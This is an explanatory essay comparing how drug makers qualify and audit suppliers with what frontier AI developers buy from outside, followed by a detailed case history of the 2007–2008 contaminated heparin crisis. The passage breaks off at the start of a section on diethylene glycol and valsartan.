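# Qualifying and auditing the suppliers of frontier AI systems

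## How drug makers approve suppliers, and what AI developers buy

In supplier qualification, a buyer decides, on evidence, whether to use a supplier, and later reviews that decision. Drug makers qualify suppliers under regulatory oversight, because few of them make a medicine from start to finish. One firm produces a chemical, another turns it into the active ingredient (the substance in a medicine that produces its effect), and a third presses the tablets. Each firm vouches for the one before it, back to the raw material, and these checks form an audit chain. Much of what a buyer must do is set by good manufacturing practice (GMP), the legally binding rules on how companies make, test and record medicines and their ingredients. The checks sometimes fail. In 2007 and 2008, contaminated heparin, a blood thinner, got through them and reached patients.

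Developers of frontier AI systems, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, also rely on other firms. They buy or download text, training tasks, trained models, computing services, safety tests and a great deal of software. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) used an automated search of public documents, starting from 36 model providers, and found about 9,700 organisations with some tie to the AI industry. This count is rough because public documents leave out private deals, and it falls to about 4,500 when the researchers drop names with fewer than three entries.

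### One ingredient, from first enquiry to periodic review

Suppose a company that makes an active ingredient wants to buy its starting material from a new supplier. A starting material is the chemical with which the regulated part of the process begins, and a significant part of its structure remains in the finished molecule. Two documents describe what the company would normally do. The first is ICH Q7, a guideline that the International Conference on Harmonisation, a joint body of regulators and the drug industry, endorsed in 2000. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes the American edition, *Q7 Good Manufacturing Practice Guidance for Active Pharmaceutical Ingredients* (2016). It is guidance, so a company may take another approach that satisfies the law. The second is the *Best practices guide for managing suppliers of API manufacturers* (2024) from APIC, a trade association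 of active-ingredient makers. It has no legal force, but it covers practical matters on which regulators give little detail, such as suppliers who refuse to let auditors in.

The company first ranks the material by its importance to the final product. In APIC's three-class example, the top class contains starting materials, contract manufacturers and the laboratories that test batches for release. Process solvents are in the middle class and cleaning solvents in the bottom one. The company scores the supplier separately on its location, finances, inspection record and the process it runs, and on whether a trader stands between it and the buyer. APIC multiplies probability by severity, each rated from 1 to 5, so the worst case scores 25. The company qualifies a supplier only for a particular material and use, so a firm with years of good deliveries of one chemical must be qualified again for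 the next. The ranking only determines how closely the company looks for faults later, so a material in too low a class gets light checks at every step that follows.

The buyer then sends a questionnaire asking who makes the material, at which site, with which subcontractors and under what quality system. The answers weed out plainly unsuitable firms at little cost, but they are the supplier's own account of itself, and the buyer has to act on them. *Supplier Questionnaires and their Way into a FDA 483*, a trade-press article, describes an Indian drug maker that FDA inspectors visited in October 2023. (A 483 is the form on which inspectors list what they object to.) The company had audited none of its active-ingredient suppliers and had sent them questionnaires instead. Some never replied, and the company used them anyway. It also qualified a supplier that admitted it ran no stability tests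 to the international standard and did not regularly test its water system. The inspectors issued a 483 with 14 observations, and three days later FDA put the plant on import alert.

For a starting material, the company also analyses trial samples and uses them in its own process to see whether the product comes out right. Good samples show that the supplier can make suitable material, but they are weaker evidence that it always will, because the supplier chooses what to send. APIC accepts paperwork alone for low-risk chemicals.

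During an on-site audit, auditors walk through the plant, watch the work and compare it with the records, so they can find dirty equipment or missing paperwork that testing samples would not reveal. APIC strongly recommends that the buyer's own qualified auditors make the first visit in person, and advises against replacing that visit with a video call, a document review or a hired auditor. FDA's *Q7 Good Manufacturing Practice Guidance for Active Pharmaceutical Ingredients* (2018), the American regulator's questions and answers on the guideline, is less strict and treats a visit to a raw-material supplier as useful but optional.

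An audit covers one site over a few days, so auditors do not see work done at other times or in a workshop that the supplier has not disclosed. One risk APIC lists is that the supplier turns out not to be the real manufacturer. Some suppliers admit customers only in groups, on a fixed date. Others refuse audits altogether, in which case the buyer should look for another supplier. If there is none, the buyer has to compensate with closer monitoring and more testing.

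The buyer and supplier then sign a quality agreement, a contract that specifies who performs each quality task and what the supplier must report. APIC's *Quality Agreement Template for Regulatory Starting Materials ("RSMs") and Critical Materials* (2025) covers 23 subjects, from laboratory controls to labelling. If the supplier is a trader, the material's manufacturer must either co-sign or accept the manufacturing clauses in a separate agreement, so the buyer may be relying on two contracts. The agreement gives the buyer the right to inspect the supplier and be told about problems, but the buyer can still discover a breach only through an audit, a test or the supplier's own report.

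In APIC's scheme, the quality unit, a department independent of production, then has sole authority to approve or reject the supplier. It bases its decision on the file, so it can catch gaps and contradictions there but not problems that nobody collected evidence of. In exceptional cases, the company may order before the file is complete if it writes a risk assessment, but it must close the gaps before it releases the active ingredient.

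Once deliveries begin, each one goes into quarantine. Staff check containers and labels for damage and tampering, then take samples and test them. Each batch comes with a certificate of analysis, the supplier's own statement of test results. FDA recommends in Q7 that the certificate include the batch number and release date, every test with its limits and numerical results, a dated signature from the supplier's quality unit, and the original manufacturer's name and address. The buyer compares the results with its specification, the list of tests and limits that a material must meet for acceptance. The buyer should completely analyse at least three batches before reducing its own testing, and repeat a complete analysis at intervals to check whether the certificates remain reliable.

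The buyer still runs its own identity test on each batch to confirm that the material is what the label says. Reading the label is not enough, except for a few groups such as highly toxic raw materials, for which the buyer may rely on the certificate and a visual check if it can justify doing so. The Australian medicines regulator, the TGA, uses a similar three-batch norm for makers of complementary medicines and forbids brokers from copying the manufacturer's results onto their own letterhead. It also suggests comparing the buyer's results statistically with the supplier's, which can reveal drift that no single batch would show.

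Tests on incoming materials detect only the defects they are designed to detect. APIC's examples of hidden defects include new impurities that routine tests miss, traces of other products, and faults that emerge after a buyer has released material based only on the supplier's certificate. FDA also points out that the tests listed on the certificate may not match the buyer's specification.

A supplier's process can change after passing every check, so the buyer relies on change notification, the supplier's duty to tell it before altering how a product is made. The changes listed in APIC's template include a new owner, a new synthetic route, different solvents or catalysts, the reuse of recovered solvents, a looser specification, a different type of equipment, and a move to another site or a subcontractor. Each firm in the chain should notify its next customer until the information reaches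 the maker of the finished drug. Notification catches only the changes that a supplier knows about and discloses. As a partial safeguard, Q7 recommends that makers of active ingredients keep an impurity profile, a record of the impurities normally present in a batch, and compare it at intervals with earlier data, because a shift can reveal a changed material or process. Under Q7, ingredients from plants or animal tissue normally don't need this profile.

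The last step is periodic review. In APIC's example schedule, the buyer of a high-risk material audits the supplier again after one, three or five years, depending on the supplier's risk score, or sooner if there is a serious complaint. The review uses records of rejected batches, complaints and late or poor answers, so it is suited to finding slow decline. But suppliers with clean records are audited less often, so a supplier whose faults don't appear in the record gets less scrutiny.

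### The US rule on incoming components

Once the starting material has been made into an active ingredient, it goes to the company that makes the tablets. That company must comply with section 211.84 of title 21 of the US Code of Federal Regulations, which dates from 1978 and is published in the government's online edition, the eCFR, as *Testing and approval or rejection of components, drug product containers, and closures*. The manufacturer must hold back each lot of a component until its quality control unit releases it. It must run at least one test to verify the identity of each component, using a specific identity test if one exists. It must also test each component against all appropriate written specifications for purity, strength and quality.

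The rule allows an exception to that last duty. The manufacturer may accept a "report of analysis" from the supplier, in effect a certificate of analysis, instead of testing for purity, strength and quality itself. It may do so only if it performs at least one specific identity test and "establishes the reliability of the supplier's analyses" by validating the supplier's results "at appropriate intervals".

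The conditions guard against different failures. An identity test catches the wrong drum or the wrong label. A specific identity test distinguishes the substance from similar ones, for instance by comparing its infrared spectrum with a reference sample's. The test doesn't have to measure what else is in the drum, so a mixture can pass. Validation catches a supplier whose figures are wrong or invented, but only at the next check and only for the listed properties.

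Section 211.84 sets no interval or number of batches, and it does not mention visits to the supplier. The figure of three batches comes from Q7, which covers purchases one link further up the supply chain. The inspectors in India still objected to the lack of audits, and the statute behind the rule is broader than the section. Under the statute, GMP includes "managing the risk of and establishing the safety of raw materials". Manufacturers must also keep records of supplier qualification, which FDA inspectors can examine.

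### How developers train a model

A large language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, and a fixed procedure that uses them to continue a text. Training sets the weights. In pretraining, a program goes through an enormous body of text, has the model predict each next fragment, and adjusts the weights to reduce the errors. This produces a base model, which other developers can train further or build on. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) notes that pretraining takes so many resources that few organisations do it. The others start from a model that someone else has pretrained.

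Fine-tuning trains a base model further on a smaller, chosen set of data, such as exemplary answers to legal questions. It can change all the weights, or leave them unchanged and train a small add-on called an adapter, which works reliably only with the exact version of the base model it was built for. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, a program or a second model scores the attempts, and the training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A task with this kind of automatic scoring is called a training environment. People can also rank pairs of answers, and the developer then trains the model towards the ones they preferred.

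An open-weight model has published weights, so anyone can download, run and alter it. The training data and method often stay private. Other developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access to the model over the internet.

A programmer can work out what ordinary software does by reading its source code, but nobody can infer a model's behaviour just by looking at its weights. An inspector also cannot check the weights by repeating the training, because two runs of the same procedure on the same machine give different weights, as Cesarano and Monperrus explain. A hash, a short fingerprint that a computer derives from a file, confirms that the file arrived unaltered but does not show how the model was trained.

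### What a developer takes from outside

*Identifying the Supply Chain of AI for Trustworthiness and Risk Management* (2025) divides AI supply into data, models, programs and infrastructure, and distinguishes those who create a component from those who host it. This distinction is useful because the firm that delivers a component often did not make it.

Public web pages supply much of the text for pretraining. Developers run their own crawlers or take copies from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that gives its archives away. They receive page text with addresses and dates. They can read any page they choose, but not all of them, and they have little information about who wrote a page or why. A crawling service may also change how it removes duplicates, and a developer that doesn't record the state of the source won't notice the change in its dataset. Cesarano and Monperrus describe the case of LAION-5B,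 a collection of five billion samples used to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory identified 1,008 instances of child sexual abuse material in it, and nobody could list all the models that other developers had derived from it.

Other data comes from data vendors, companies that sell training data or the work of people who write and grade it. Cen and colleagues name Scale AI and Mercor as examples. The vendor delivers labelled examples, written answers or rankings. The buyer can read these and knows what instructions it gave, but it usually knows much less about who did the work and how the vendor settled their disagreements, both of which affect the result. In *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025), the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, proposes addressing this with a manifest that records each source's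 version, origin, checksum and size, and every processing step. The manifest covers a vendor's work only to the extent that the vendor supplies the entries.

Start-ups such as Mechanize and some of the data vendors sell training environments. Each is a piece of software that includes a simulated workplace or a codebase, a set of tasks, and a program that scores attempts. If the seller hands over the code, the buyer can run it, read the scoring rules and try to cheat them. The buyer will find it harder to tell where the tasks came from, or whether the scores reward the behaviour it wants.

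Meta, Mistral, Alibaba, DeepSeek and others have published open-weight base models, many of them through the hosting site Hugging Face. The largest frontier developers mostly pretrain their own, so this purchase matters most to downstream companies. A download contains the weights, a tokenizer (the file that sets how text is split into fragments), a licence and usually a description. The buyer has all the weights but usually only the publisher's account of the training. Model files can also carry ordinary malware. Cesarano and Monperrus report that in February 2024 researchers disclosed roughly one hundred models on Hugging Face that ran an attacker's code on any machine that loaded them.

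A developer can also pay another company to fine-tune or run a model. OpenAI, the specialist firm Fireworks and the large cloud companies sell such services. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) describes fine-tuning as joint production, in which the provider supplies the base model and computing, and the customer supplies its own data and expertise. The customer sees its inputs and the model's outputs, but may see nothing of the machines or their settings. For example, a host can store the weights at lower numerical precision to save memory, which may change the model's accuracy without changing its name. Providers also replace models. In one widely cited test, GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% in three months, and customers had no public record of changes to consult. The drop is good evidence that the model's behaviour changed, but weaker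 evidence that it had lost an ability. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026) notes that parties in these chains do not necessarily see or control one another's components.

Suppliers of evaluation services examine the buyer's product. Companies such as Irregular and nonprofits such as METR test models for dangerous abilities or misbehaviour, often before release. The developer receives the findings, but how much it sees of the test tasks and scoring varies by arrangement. Developers also download public test suites and run them in-house. The Coalition for Secure AI treats each test set and testing tool as a separate supply, with dependencies that an attacker could exploit.

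Software libraries, which developers use to handle data and to train and serve models, are mostly free and are written by companies, universities and volunteers. Cesarano and Monperrus found that a typical set of 48 open-source projects depended on 11,508 packages, with roughly 392 million lines of code. Buyers can read the source code, though no buyer reads that much, and for some packages they can rebuild the program from source and compare the result with the download. An attacker who controls a project's build system can publish altered code under a valid signature.

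By function, each of these components has a rough counterpart among a drug maker's purchases:

| AI developer's purchase | What the buyer can see | Drug maker's nearest purchase | Usual checks on the drug side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web data | Page text and addresses, seldom the author's purpose | Raw material from plants or animals | Tests and limits for contaminants from the source |
| Purchased data and training environments | Finished items or code, seldom the people and methods behind them | Starting material | Questionnaire, trial samples, audit, quality agreement |
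| Base model | Weights, seldom the training data or procedure | Active ingredient | Identity test, plus full tests or a validated certificate |
| Fine-tuning and hosting | Its own data and the model's answers | Contract manufacturer or outside warehouse | Written agreement, right to audit, notice of changes |
| Evaluation services | Findings, and some of the test material | Contract laboratory | Audit, quality agreement |
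| Software libraries | All the source code, in principle | Software that affects quality | Checks in proportion to risk |

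## Contaminated heparin, 2007–2008

Doctors give the blood thinner heparin before heart surgery and dialysis, usually into a vein. Drug makers extract it almost entirely from the lining of pig intestines. In late 2007, dialysis patients in several US states began having severe allergic-type reactions within minutes of starting treatment. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) described the outbreak in *Acute Allergic-Type Reactions Among Patients Undergoing Hemodialysis* (2008), while the cause was still unknown. Most of the patients had received heparin from Baxter, which supplied about half of the US market. The cause turned out to be oversulfated chondroitin sulfate (OSCS), a cheap synthetic substance that had entered the raw material and passed all the standard tests.

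### From pig intestines to Baxter's vials

Baxter bought the active ingredient for its heparin from Scientific Protein Laboratories (SPL), a Wisconsin company. *Statement of David G. Strunce* (2008), testimony to Congress by SPL's chief executive, describes the Chinese supply chain. Slaughterhouses sold intestines to small workshops, which separated the casings from the lining and processed the lining into dry, granular crude heparin. Consolidators combined crude heparin from many workshops into larger lots. SPL purified those lots into the active ingredient at its Wisconsin plant or, from 2004, at Changzhou SPL, a joint venture in China with just over 30 employees. Baxter then used the ingredient to make sterile vials of heparin for injection.

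Strunce said that SPL had not gone to China just for a lower price, since Chinese crude sometimes cost more than North American material. North America had too few pigs to meet demand, and China slaughtered about five times as many as the United States.

The checks were weakest at the workshops. FDA did not usually inspect makers of crude heparin before the crisis, according to *Food and Drug Administration* (2010), a review by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office. In the 20 months before the crisis, FDA inspected no Chinese heparin firms. The Changzhou plant began to audit and approve individual workshops only in 2006, and this did not keep out material from other workshops. In February 2008, FDA inspectors found that crude heparin the plant received in August 2006 included material from an "unacceptable workshop vendor", and that the plant had used it in heparin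 for the American market. Some vendor records from before March 2006 were missing. FDA noted in a later warning letter that the plant had conceded its supplier qualification was inadequate.

SPL had paid more attention to the consolidators, auditing them on site for more than a decade and making trial batches from their samples before approving them. But each consolidator blended material from different workshops, so bad material from one workshop spread through the whole lot, and testing the lot could not show who had sent it. Changzhou SPL bought from two consolidators, and when it checked one of them, Techpool, it was checking its own part-owner. Vote Smart's *Hearing of the Oversight and Investigations Subcommittee*, a transcript, includes a committee investigator's explanation that Techpool owned 45% of the plant and operated next door.

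### Approval without an inspection

In February 2004 Baxter asked FDA to approve Changzhou SPL as an alternative source of heparin's active ingredient. FDA agreed in June without inspecting the plant. Staff of the House Subcommittee on Oversight and Investigations, in *Staff Testimony* (2008), traced the omission to an FDA chemist who, when requesting an inspection, picked "Changzhou Pharmaceutical" instead of "Changzhou SPL Pharmaceutical" from a drop-down menu. He entered the correct file numbers for Baxter's application and for the plant, but the computer system did not compare them with the name. FDA had visited the other plant in 2002, when it was making a diuretic and an antibiotic, and the official in charge of foreign inspections decided it needed no new visit. Extracting heparin from animal tissue is very different from making those drugs, so the 2002 visit would have been poor evidence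 even if it had been to the right plant. The Chinese authorities did not make up for the missed inspection, because they had Changzhou SPL listed as a chemical plant, not a licensed drug maker.

When Baxter began taking the ingredient in 2004, it had not audited the plant itself. It relied on an audit that Wyeth, another drug company, had done in December 2002, shortly before Baxter acquired Wyeth's heparin business. Baxter's chief executive explained this in testimony that a newspaper printed as *Parkinson: Heparin contamination was deliberate*. The plant had not yet supplied anyone when Wyeth audited it. It had run three validation lots, which are batches made to show that a process works, and did not start regular production until 2004.

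Baxter first audited the plant itself in September 2007. According to the committee investigator, it sent one person for one day. FDA sent two people for five days when it inspected the plant five months later. They found that the plant could not show that its process removed impurities, had not verified its test methods under actual conditions of use, used unsuitable equipment, and had no adequate system for evaluating its suppliers of crude. FDA then blocked imports from the plant. The House staff concluded that either Baxter's auditors were "less than competent" or the plant had deteriorated badly within months. Baxter said its own audit had found similar problems, according to the trade journal Pharmaceutical Technology. If so, Baxter kept the supplier despite those findings.

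A better audit of this plant would probably not have kept OSCS out. Parkinson regretted that Baxter had not done its own audit in 2004, but was unsure whether one would have made a difference. Janet Woodcock, who led FDA's drug centre, said that inspecting the plant would not have prevented the problem, according to BioPharm International's *Heparin Products the Target of Deliberate Adulteration, Says Baxter CEO* (2008). The House staff accepted that inspectors in 2004 could not have found a substance that arrived later. FDA also eventually linked 12 Chinese companies to contaminated heparin in 11 countries, and much of that heparin had never passed through SPL.

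Strunce went further and denied any relationship between FDA's findings and the contamination. That is fair for the equipment findings but harder to accept for the supplier finding, because OSCS came in with the crude heparin, and the plant had used crude from a workshop it should have excluded. A thorough auditor could have seen that the plant had poor control over where its raw material came from, though they would not have seen the contaminant itself.

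### How the contaminant passed the tests

Baxter's tests did not detect the contaminant, although Parkinson said that the company tested every lot of the ingredient and went beyond the standards of the United States Pharmacopeia (USP), the organisation that sets the official quality tests for medicines sold in the United States.

Heparin is difficult to test because it is a mixture of many similar sugar chains of different lengths, so an analyst cannot simply check for one molecule. The older standards therefore focused on measuring how much a sample delayed clotting in blood or plasma. *Tools for the Quality Control of Pharmaceutical Heparin* identifies the method's assumption that a diluted sample will be weaker and so will fail. This is true of samples diluted with sugar or starch, but not if the diluent also slows clotting.

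Oversulfated chondroitin sulfate (OSCS) slows clotting. Chemists make it by adding sulfate groups to chondroitin sulfate, an abundant substance from animal cartilage that is sold as a joint supplement. Ordinary chondroitin sulfate is a normal component of crude heparin, and purification removes it. The oversulfated form does not occur in nature, as far as FDA's scientists knew, and it behaves enough like heparin to pass the standard tests for it.

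Purification did not remove the OSCS either. Parkinson explained that manufacturers add ethanol to a solution of impure heparin, which makes the most polar molecules (roughly, those with the most electric charge) drop out first. In normal crude heparin, these are the heparin molecules. OSCS has even more sulfate groups than heparin and is more polar, so it dropped out too and the manufacturer collected it with the heparin.

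Adulteration of this kind defeats more than one of the usual checks on a supplier. Every figure on SPL's certificate of analysis could have been accurate. A buyer who validated the certificate by repeating the listed tests would have got the same results, and an identity test of the same kind would have correctly confirmed that the drum contained heparin. The material could have passed through the supply chain without anyone after the adulterator lying or being careless in the laboratory.

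Two other methods, nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) spectroscopy and capillary electrophoresis (CE), exposed it. NMR places a sample in a strong magnetic field and records how certain atomic nuclei respond. The response depends on the atoms around each nucleus, so a foreign substance adds its own signals. CE uses an electric field to draw molecules through a very thin tube, where they separate by charge and size, and a detector records them as distinct peaks. When scientists compared heparin from recalled lots with heparin from other lots, the recalled heparin showed extra NMR signals and an extra CE peak. Because both methods detect what is in a sample instead of measuring its effect, the analysts could see that the heparin contained a foreign substance before they had identified it.

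FDA took 28 samples of active ingredient at the Changzhou plant, and 20 contained the contaminant, OSCS. In some samples it made up roughly 2% to 50% of the material, FDA told reporters on 19 March 2008. SPL also tested the reserve samples it had kept of incoming Chinese crude, and some were positive. According to GAO, OSCS first reached SPL's supply in 2006, and the earliest contaminated crude found in samples kept by various firms dated from May of that year. Buyers had therefore been accepting contaminated crude for well over a year before anyone noticed the reactions.

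Strunce told Congress that no official body had required NMR or CE for this purpose and that the industry did not use them. One manufacturer seems to have been an exception. According to a letter from the Senate Finance Committee (2008), it had a traceable supply chain and was already using one of the two methods, and it appears to have escaped contamination. A single case cannot show whether the test or the tracing protected the company, but it weakens the claim that nobody could have caught OSCS at the time.

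### A recall delayed to avoid a shortage

According to GAO's timeline, FDA received its first report of reactions in dialysis patients on 4 January 2008. Investigators initially suspected a medical device. CDC received its first report on 7 January and told FDA two days later that Baxter's heparin might be responsible. Baxter recalled nine lots on 17 January.

Reports kept arriving, some involving other lots, and Baxter told FDA that it wanted to recall almost all of its heparin. On 8 February they agreed to wait, because the only other large supplier, APP Pharmaceuticals, could not yet cover the whole market and hospitals had no adequate substitute for heparin in surgery and dialysis. No test could yet separate good lots from bad, so they had to either leave suspect heparin on sale or withdraw a great deal of sound heparin with it. FDA advised doctors who had only Baxter's product to use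 the lowest necessary dose, give it slowly and watch the patient closely. Baxter expanded the recall on 29 February, once FDA had established that APP could meet demand.

The reserve supply was less separate than it looked, because APP's main supplier was one of the Chinese manufacturers that other countries had linked to contaminated heparin. FDA investigated the manufacturer and concluded that the heparin APP was selling in the United States was clean. If it had found otherwise, both halves of the American supply would have been in doubt.

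FDA had a rough screening method by late February. It identified the type of contaminant on 5 March, published test methods the next day, and identified the specific contaminant, OSCS, on 17 March. It held an international conference on 17 and 18 April, and its heparin task force stopped meeting regularly on 27 May.

FDA lacked the instruments and expertise to do this alone and brought in five outside scientists. Two of them worked unpaid, at FDA's spoken request, and both were paid consultants to two of the main firms associated with the contaminated heparin. One of the two was also a co-founder, director and part-owner of a third firm, which lent about 30 staff to the work and had an application for its own heparin product pending before FDA. FDA officials knew of these ties but told GAO that they had too little time to deal with them, that their own staff could judge the scientists' input,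 and that the help had no effect on the application, which FDA approved in July 2010.

GAO objected that FDA had not weighed the conflicts of interest, fully disclosed them, or consulted its ethics officials. It did not dispute the science, and other researchers later confirmed that the contaminant was OSCS. In October 2010 FDA issued rules on using unpaid experts in emergencies. Few people had understood heparin well enough to find the contaminant, and some of the best qualified worked for companies with a stake in the result.

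### Reactions, deaths and what China disputed

Two papers in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2008 connected OSCS to the reactions. For one of them, Takashi Kei Kishimoto of Momenta Pharmaceuticals and colleagues screened 29 lots of heparin from FDA without knowing which were linked to reactions, according to The Hospitalist. HealthDay's *Heparin Contaminant Activates Contact System* reported that all 13 suspect lots contained OSCS. In human plasma, the contaminated heparin activated kallikrein, an enzyme that leads the body to release bradykinin, which widens blood vessels. It also generated fragments of immune proteins that can set off severe allergic-type reactions. In pigs, infusions of contaminated heparin or of synthetic OSCS lowered blood pressure. These findings supplied a mechanism consistent with what doctors had seen in patients.

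In the other paper, David Blossom of CDC and colleagues studied the patients. They identified 152 reactions in 113 people between 19 November 2007 and 31 January 2008, according to Pharmaceutical Technology (2008). They then compared 21 dialysis facilities that had reported reactions with 23 that had not. All of the affected facilities used Baxter's heparin, compared with 4% of the others, according to NEJM Clinician. For 130 reactions, the researchers had information on the lots in the facility, and in 98.5% of these cases the facility had contaminated heparin that the patient could have received. They knew the exact lot given in only 54 cases, and in 52 of those it was contaminated. The comparison between facilities doesn't depend on laboratory work. Together, the two papers make a strong case that OSCS caused the outbreak.

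6abc's *Heparin* (2008) reported that in April 2008 FDA linked the contaminated heparin to 81 deaths in the United States, and the House staff wrote of "at least 81". Later accounts give higher figures. *Congressmen Slam FDA's Handling of Investigation Into Tainted Chinese Heparin* (Brennan, 2016) gives 149, while *Heparin Mimetics* mentions 246 recorded deaths among patients receiving heparin in the period. FDA's public counts covered reported deaths among patients who had received heparin, and for most of them the agency could not establish whether the heparin was contaminated.

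GAO reviewed the 94 death reports from the first three months of 2008 that FDA had analysed. Only 13 gave a lot number. Five of the patients had received contaminated heparin and seven had received clean heparin. For the other 82, it was unknown whether the heparin was contaminated. FDA judged heparin a "probable or likely" cause of three deaths, all among those 82. It rated none of the five deaths after contaminated heparin higher than "possible". Many of the patients had several serious illnesses, any of which could have killed them.

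The monthly figures suggest that the contaminant killed people. From January to October 2007, FDA's database shows between 7 and 16 reported deaths a month among patients given heparin. The number rose to 42 in December, 50 in January and 54 in February, then fell to 3 by May. These raw counts include duplicates, and publicity encourages reporting, so subtracting the usual level from the peak would not give a reliable total of deaths caused by the contaminant.

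China's government questioned both what had caused the reactions and where the contamination had happened. Woodcock acknowledged that Chinese officials were sceptical that anyone had established a link between OSCS and the reactions, according to BioPharm International. Their doubts had some support, because by March 2008 at least ten countries had found OSCS in their heparin but only the United States and Germany had seen an increase in reactions. Experts told GAO that countries differ in the type of heparin they use, how they give it and how they report reactions. American doctors tend to give a large dose quickly, which makes a dangerous fall in blood pressure more likely. Patients' responses differ too. *Complement C1 Esterase Inhibitor Levels Linked to Infections* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2012) noted that most people who received contaminated heparin had no reaction, and showed in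 plasma that the effect of OSCS depends heavily on the level of one protective protein.

Chinese officials also told FDA that the contamination had not happened in China, but the evidence indicates that it had. SPL found OSCS in crude heparin from Chinese suppliers that it had kept unprocessed. SPL had an interest in placing the fault earlier in the supply chain, but companies that never dealt with SPL found the same substance in their own heparin, and Chinese firms recalled heparin in China after the government ordered tests.

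### The motive

The FDA regards the case as economically motivated adulteration. Its working definition is the fraudulent, intentional substitution or addition of a substance to make a product seem more valuable or to make it cheaper to produce. An FDA official told the House staff that OSCS cost about $20 a kilogram to make and crude heparin about $2,000. An industry insider estimated that the adulterators had used one to three tons of OSCS and made a profit of $1 million to $3 million, according to a fact sheet from the Pew Charitable Trusts, a nonprofit. At the official's prices, that quantity would have brought in about $2 million to $6 million, so the estimate is reliable only to an order of magnitude.

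Scarcity probably made the fraud more attractive. A virus had reduced China's pig herds, and the cost of heparin more than doubled between May and November 2007. But the earliest contaminated crude heparin dates from May 2006, so the price rise cannot explain why the fraud began. The rise fits better with the view of FDA's investigators that Chinese makers of crude heparin added more OSCS over time.

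Nobody has direct proof of intent, but an accident is hard to believe. Someone had to modify the chondroitin sulfate chemically, and the result turned up in the crude heparin of many suppliers for more than a year, always in a product that it could imitate at a hundredth of the cost. In March 2008 Woodcock would not rule out an accident, pointing out that laboratories around the world experiment with such compounds. One group of researchers suggested that the OSCS came from a by-product of heparin production rather than from cartilage, but another study found this unlikely.

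The fraud resembles one from a year earlier, when the FDA found melamine in wheat gluten for pet food. The usual test for protein measures nitrogen, and melamine is rich in nitrogen, so adding it made poor gluten appear to contain more protein. Both additives worked because the test measured a proxy for what the buyer wanted. Ordinary impurities don't tend to imitate the product, but a substance chosen to pass a published test will pass it every time, so testing more batches the same way will not detect it.

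### Refusals upstream

After the recall, investigators had to trace the heparin back through the supply chain. Baxter sent people to examine its supply chain in 2008, but workshops and consolidators would not let them in. Two consolidators refused to give FDA full access, and one of them would not let inspectors walk through its laboratory or see its records.

FDA classified both visits as "no action indicated", the result it gives when it finds nothing that calls for a response, so the firms that refused got the same result as firms that had allowed an inspection and passed. It did not go back or put the firms on import alert. Officials told GAO that they had seen no violations, but this means little because the inspectors could not see the laboratory. The officials also said that a refusal was not normally grounds for stopping goods at the border, and that at least one of the firms did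 not ship directly to the United States. GAO checked the import data and found that both had shipped directly in 2006, the year OSCS first appeared in SPL's supply.

The Chinese government blocked other ways to trace the contamination. Its drug regulator sealed some firms' stocks of heparin and told them not to break the seals, which kept at least one manufacturer from working out which of its suppliers had sent contaminated crude heparin. That manufacturer finished its investigation about a year later and permanently dropped two suppliers. In June 2008 American officials asked China's Ministry of Public Security to consider a joint criminal investigation. The ministry wanted a referral from the drug regulator first, but the regulator declined, saying it had no jurisdiction over exports.

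### What changed, and what nobody found out

USP added the new methods to its heparin standard in June 2008. Since a further revision in October 2009, manufacturers have had to use NMR and chromatography, another technique for separating the components of a mixture, both to identify heparin and to show that it contains no OSCS. FDA also collected 141 samples of imports by the end of June 2010 and found OSCS in three, including one from a shipment of crude heparin in December 2008, months after the crisis had officially ended. Baxter set up a group of scientists to think about how a counterfeiter might attack its products, which at least addresses the weakness that let OSCS through.

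Tracing crude heparin has gone less well. FDA issued guidance on monitoring its quality, and Congress later added supplier oversight to the drug statute. But Brennan describes a letter in which five members of Congress complained that FDA had taken until 2012 to put more than 20 suppliers of contaminated crude on import alert. In the meantime, some had kept supplying manufacturers that exported to the United States. In 2014 FDA warned another Chinese manufacturer, Beijing Shunxin Meihua, for keeping inspectors out of parts of its site. Its supplier list included a company with the same address as a firm on import alert, probably the same business under a new name.

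Similar problems kept appearing. French inspectors reported that Dongying Tiandong, another Chinese maker, had manipulated DNA results that showed ruminant material in crude from approved suppliers. Its supplier audits had not covered traceability to the slaughterhouse. FDA has also warned a Chinese contract laboratory that tests heparin, according to *Heparin in the FDA's Focus once more*. RAPS (2020), a regulatory news service, reported that in 2020 FDA told another manufacturer that its quality system cast doubt on the traceability of its crude.

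The 2016 letter lists leads that FDA did not follow. A foreign regulator inspected two Chinese heparin firms in 2008 and passed on its findings, which FDA did not pursue. FDA investigators had also heard credible allegations that firms were stockpiling contaminated heparin, and the members of Congress asked whether any of it had been recycled into later exports. They also pointed out that China's legal slaughterhouses did not kill enough pigs to account for the heparin the country exported, let alone what it used at home. This shortfall, which can be calculated without access to a workshop, suggests that some of the raw material came from undeclared sources. FDA never established at which workshop or consolidator the OSCS was added, and nobody has identified who added it.

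## Poisoned glycerin and impure valsartan

Whoever adulterated the heparin chose a substance that passed the standard tests, but diethylene glycol (DEG), a much older contaminant of medicines, is easier to detect. DEG is a sweet industrial solvent used in some antifreeze. Counterfeiters sell it as glycerin, the syrup that sweetens and thickens many liquid medicines, because the two look alike and DEG is cheaper. The body turns DEG into an acid that damages the kidneys, and in outbreaks among children it often kills more than 70% of those who fall ill. *Protective factors against acute kidney injury in children exposed to diethylene glycol-contaminated medicines* (2026) counts at least 15 major outbreaks since 1937, when 107 people in the United States died from a medicine that contained it.

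Companies recalled the blood-pressure drug valsartan in 2018 because it contained a carcinogen. The carcinogen was a byproduct of a change the manufacturer had made to its production process, not the result of counterfeiting.

### Forty-six barrels

In 2006 a Panamanian government laboratory made 260,000 bottles of cold medicine with syrup from 46 barrels labelled as glycerin. In their New York Times series *A Toxic Pipeline*, Bogdanich and Hooker (2008) traced the barrels through three trading companies to the Taixing Glycerine Factory in Hengxiang, a country town in eastern China.

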